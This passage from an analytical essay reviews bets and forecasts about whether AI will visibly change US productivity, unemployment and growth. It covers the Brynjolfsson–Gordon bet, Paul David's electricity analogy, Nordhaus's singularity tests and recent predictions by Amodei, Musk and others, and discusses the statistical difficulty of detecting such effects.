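It is harder to write a bet that depends on whether AI caused a change. A very high threshold can partly solve this, since few things besides AI could make the US economy grow by 15 percent in a year, which last happened during the mobilisation for the Second World War. The writer Freddie deBoer used high thresholds for this reason when he offered to bet that the economy would stay "normal" through February 2029. His offer, quoted in *AI and the Economy*, covers unemployment, GDP, wages and inequality. Readers objected that he could hardly lose with an unemployment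 threshold of 18 percent. He replied that unemployment had reached 15 percent during the pandemic, and that he had struggled to find thresholds that only AI, and not some other catastrophe, would push the economy past. The 18 percent threshold makes a false alarm unlikely, but AI could raise unemployment to 12 percent and the bet would still count the economy as normal on that measure.

Official statistics might also miss the effect that a bet is about. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky raised the extreme case in which AI systems produce huge amounts for their own purposes and no country's GDP includes it. Another bet, quoted in *Explosive Growth Bet*, partly addresses this problem by also counting energy use. Matthew Barnett wins if either world output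 or world energy use exceeds 130 percent of its previous peak by 2043, so unrecorded production could still count through the energy it used.

### Paul David's comparison with electricity

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electric power to explain Solow's puzzle. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but US manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The bigger gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out factories to suit the work. David argued that computers were at an early stage of a similar process.

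The boom that followed supports his argument. It began only five years after his paper, and its cause also fits. According to The Economist's article in Mint, much of the revival came from retail, where computers transformed logistics and stock management, and not from Silicon Valley.

But David did not say when the acceleration would come or how large it would be, so a boom at almost any time in the next few decades would have seemed to prove him right. If computers had followed electricity's schedule of about forty years, counted from the first microprocessor in 1971, the boom would have started around 2011. The actual boom had ended several years earlier. David's comparison is good evidence that a slow start does not mean a technology has failed, but it gives little indication of how long the delay should be.

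The same forty-year delay for AI would end in 2052 if counted from the spread of deep learning around 2012, or in 2062 if counted from ChatGPT. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* reports that Brynjolfsson expects a much shorter delay because people can use AI without special hardware or skills. Ease of use should speed up adoption, but firms would still have to reorganise, which was the slow part for electricity.

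### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon made a bet in 2020, according to Philenews' *Το μέλλον της εργασίας με A*. The $400 stake goes to charity. Brynjolfsson wins if US private nonfarm business productivity growth averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

Brynjolfsson's forecast looked ambitious in 2020. Gordon had pointed out that productivity growth averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by one of Brynjolfsson's business partners. But the average since 1947 is 2.1 percent, so the forecast could be right even if growth were somewhat below that average.

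If the average covers 40 quarters, Gordon wins if growth over the remaining quarters averages less than

(40 × 1.8 − quarters so far × average so far) / quarters left.

The table applies this to successive releases from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Release | Latest quarter | Average growth since end of 2019 | Quarters left | Gordon needs an average below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Q3 2025 | 2.0% | 17 | 1.5% |
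| March 2026 | Q4 2025 | 2.2% | 16 | 1.2% |
| August 2026 | Q2 2026 | 2.1% | 14 | 1.2% |
| November 2026 | Q3 2026 | 2.2% | 13 | 1.0% |

Gordon's position worsened sharply between January and March, mostly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked. The revision weakened his position about as much as the next three quarters of data did. He may soon need an average below 0.9 percent, because the November figure does not reflect the later upward revision of third-quarter GDP.

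With quarterly noise of 2.7 points (the rough guess from earlier sections), the average of 13 quarters has a standard error of 0.75 points. If the underlying trend fell back to 1.5 percent immediately, Brynjolfsson would still have about a 76 percent chance of winning. If it stayed at 2.2 percent, his chance would be about 95 percent. These estimates leave out future revisions. Both are higher than the 66 percent that 14 forecasters gave him on Metaculus' *Long Bets series* and the 58 percent on Manifold's play-money market *Will 2020s US productivity average over 1.8%*. Those two forecasts may not reflect the latest data.

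Brynjolfsson can win even if AI has added nothing to growth, because growth of 1.5 percent for the rest of the decade, the same as in the previous business cycle, would bring the final average to just under 2.0 percent. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup began for reasons that predate generative AI. Daniel Rock, Brynjolfsson's co-author on the J-curve and another of his business partners, agrees that generative AI is too young to appear in economy-wide statistics, and thinks the statistics probably reflect the machine learning of the 2010s. If so, AI could be a cause of the pickup even if ChatGPT and its successors have contributed little.

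Forecasters give much lower odds when a question requires the effect to be attributed to AI. On Manifold, they gave a 28 percent chance that US output, unemployment or productivity would show a visible break by 2028 that most economists attribute directly to AI. That was less than half of Brynjolfsson's chance in the same market.

Brynjolfsson made a bolder forecast in 2021, when he and Georgios Petropoulos wrote in MIT Technology Review that a productivity surge would match or surpass the boom of the 1990s. They cited growth of 5.4 percent in the first quarter of 2021, compared with an average of 1.3 percent since 2006. Assuming the same quarterly noise, that quarter was only about one and a half standard deviations above average, so it was weak evidence. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent since the end of 2019, which puts him ahead in the bet but is still below the growth of the 1990s boom.

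### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) examines a much larger possible effect, a singularity, which it defines as a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. In its model, the outcome depends mainly on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour and ordinary machines. Falling computing costs can keep raising growth if information replaces these inputs easily. Otherwise, the inputs that computers can't replace limit growth, however cheap computing becomes.

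Nordhaus then looked for signs of the easy case in economic data. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* lists six tests. Productivity growth should speed up, but it was slowing. Capital's share of income should approach 100 percent, because machines would do nearly all the work. The other tests cover the price and quantity of capital, information technology's share of capital, and wage growth. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which the post interprets as not before 2100.

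Recent data for both of the tests just described have moved slightly towards a singularity. Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous cycle, and labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune. Neither change is close to what Nordhaus's hypothesis requires. Even if the other 47 percent went to capital and its share rose by a point every year, it would take 53 years to reach 100 percent.

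The tests are better at ruling out a singularity already under way than one later this century. Suppose AI adds 0.1 points to annual growth at first and its contribution doubles every two years. The contribution would take almost seven years to reach 1 point, and a test could easily miss it until then. It would reach 10 points less than seven years after that. The tests could therefore show little change until about a decade before growth became explosive.

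### Predictions made since 2023

Goldman Sachs has been fairly consistent about timing. In October 2023, its economists expected AI to add 0.1 points to US growth in 2027. In early 2025, Joseph Briggs, one of those economists, told Marketplace that the economy-wide effects still looked "quite negligible" and that AI would take a couple of years to show up in federal productivity data, which also points to about 2027. But an effect of 0.1 points would be too small to detect, and the forecast sets no threshold that would settle whether it was right. Productivity growth of either 1.5 or 2.5 percent in 2027 would be consistent with AI adding 0.1 points or nothing.

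Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, predicted in 2025 that AI would soon start "biting", meaning that it would noticeably improve productivity. In February 2026 The Economist found the evidence thin, and later data have done little to strengthen it. According to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), revisions in November raised the estimate of productivity growth for 2025 to 2.3 percent, but the figure for 2024 is now 3.2 percent, so growth slowed in the year he made his prediction. The slowdown doesn't prove him wrong, because he gave no deadline and didn't say how large an improvement would be noticeable.

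In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The one-year mark passed in May 2026 without such a rise, and the five-year mark is May 2030. Unemployment of 10 percent would be obvious within a month or two, but a recession could also cause it, so economists would still have to show that AI was responsible.

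Because Amodei gave no probability, low unemployment in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong either. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published by Anthropic's own research institute, describes what different rates of AI progress would imply, without forecasting which will occur. In its modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by only 0.1 percentage points by 2030, too little to stand out in the monthly figures. In its extreme scenario, nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Data for 2030 should easily distinguish these two scenarios.

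The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) reports that Elon Musk expects AI to double US growth to more than 4 percent in 2027. This is one of the few forecasts that can soon be checked, as long as it refers to growth over the whole year. Growth was already at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026)), so a single quarter above 4 percent would be little evidence that the forecast was right.

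People who expect smaller effects also make vague predictions. According to Philenews, Gordon expects AI to transform or eliminate about a third of US white-collar jobs within five years. Eliminated jobs might show up in employment data, but "transformed" could describe any job in which someone starts using a chatbot. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and experienced forecasters, and avoids much of this vagueness by asking for numbers at fixed dates. Most of its forecasts of economic effects are for 2030 or later.

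The table sorts the main forecasts by their status at the end of November 2026.

| Forecast | What would count | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul David, 1990 | Computers raise productivity after a delay | None | Resolved: broadly right |
| Professional forecasters, 1992–1998 | Productivity growth of 1.5% a year | Ten years | Missed: too low |
| Professional forecasters, 2004 | Productivity growth of 2.5% a year | Ten years | Missed: too high |
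| Brynjolfsson, bet with Gordon | Productivity growth above 1.8% a year | End of 2029 | On course |
| Nordhaus, 2015 | No singularity in the near future | 2100, on one reading | On course |
| DeBoer | Economy stays within stated limits | February 2029 | On course |
| Musk | US growth above 4% | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei on unemployment | 10–20% | May 2030 | Not yet due |
| MacAskill's side | Growth of 15% in a year, per person | End of 2033 | Not yet due |
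| Barnett | World output or energy use 30% above its peak | Start of 2043 | Not yet due |
| Goldman Sachs | AI becomes measurable in US data | About 2027 | Too vague: no threshold |
| Bessent | AI starts "biting" | "Soon" | Too vague |
| Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos, 2021 | A surge like that of the 1990s | None | Too vague: no deadline, not reached so far |
| Gordon on white-collar jobs | A third transformed or eliminated | Five years | Too vague |

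### Whether the errors run in one direction

The two clear misses in the table were in opposite directions, and both came from surveys of economists forecasting productivity in general. Kalra and Paddock's study of driverless cars was also wrong, because injury data became informative much sooner than its main example suggested. Three errors are too few to show a bias. If errors were equally likely in either direction, three would all be in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. It would take six independent errors in the same direction to bring that probability below 5 percent.

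A list of failed forecasts compiled before a clear effect has appeared would make forecasters look too optimistic even if their errors were balanced, because only forecasts that expected an effect too soon can have failed by then. For example, a forecast of a visible effect by the end of 2026 is wrong if nobody has found one by that date, but a forecast of no visible effect before 2040 can be shown wrong only after an effect appears.

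The sample of forecasts also has a selection bias. People remember David's paper partly because a boom followed it, and newspapers are more likely to report a forecast of 15 percent growth than one of 2 percent. Two people bet only when they disagree strongly and can find a threshold at which each expects to win.

### Errors of size and errors of timing

A forecaster can be wrong about how large an effect will be, how soon it will begin, or how long the data will take to show it. Forecasts of size can differ widely even when they use the same method. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Acemoglu and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula for total factor productivity but reached very different conclusions because they put different numbers into it.

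Some people who call AI forecasts exaggerated still expect effects large enough to detect. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable expectation. That is still 2 to 3 percentage points above today's rate of about 2 percent. If growth rose to that level all at once, and if GDP growth is about as noisy as productivity growth, a statistical test would detect the change within roughly two to four years. Moll and Imas therefore disagree with Amodei mainly about how large the effect will be in that period, and much less about whether it will be visible.

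In the Korea Times article, an Oxford academic similarly argues that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the US economy, total output would rise by only 20 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, more than the 1.5 points Goldman Sachs projected. This would be one of the larger effects economists have forecast, although the article presents it as a limit on AI's benefits. Data would probably show the increase within about five years.

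A forecast that is wrong about the size of an effect can look wrong about its timing. A step change half as large takes four times as long to detect. Someone who expected 1.5 points a year and got 0.75 would therefore see no clear effect for many years, and might conclude that the effect was late when it had arrived on time but was smaller than expected.

Adoption data can help distinguish the two errors. If adoption stalls well below the half of businesses that Goldman Sachs' economists consider necessary for a boom, and productivity does not accelerate, they will have been wrong about how quickly AI spreads but may still be right about its eventual effect. If most firms use AI heavily for several years and productivity still grows at its old rate, it becomes more likely that they overestimated the effect, although a J-curve could still obscure some of it.
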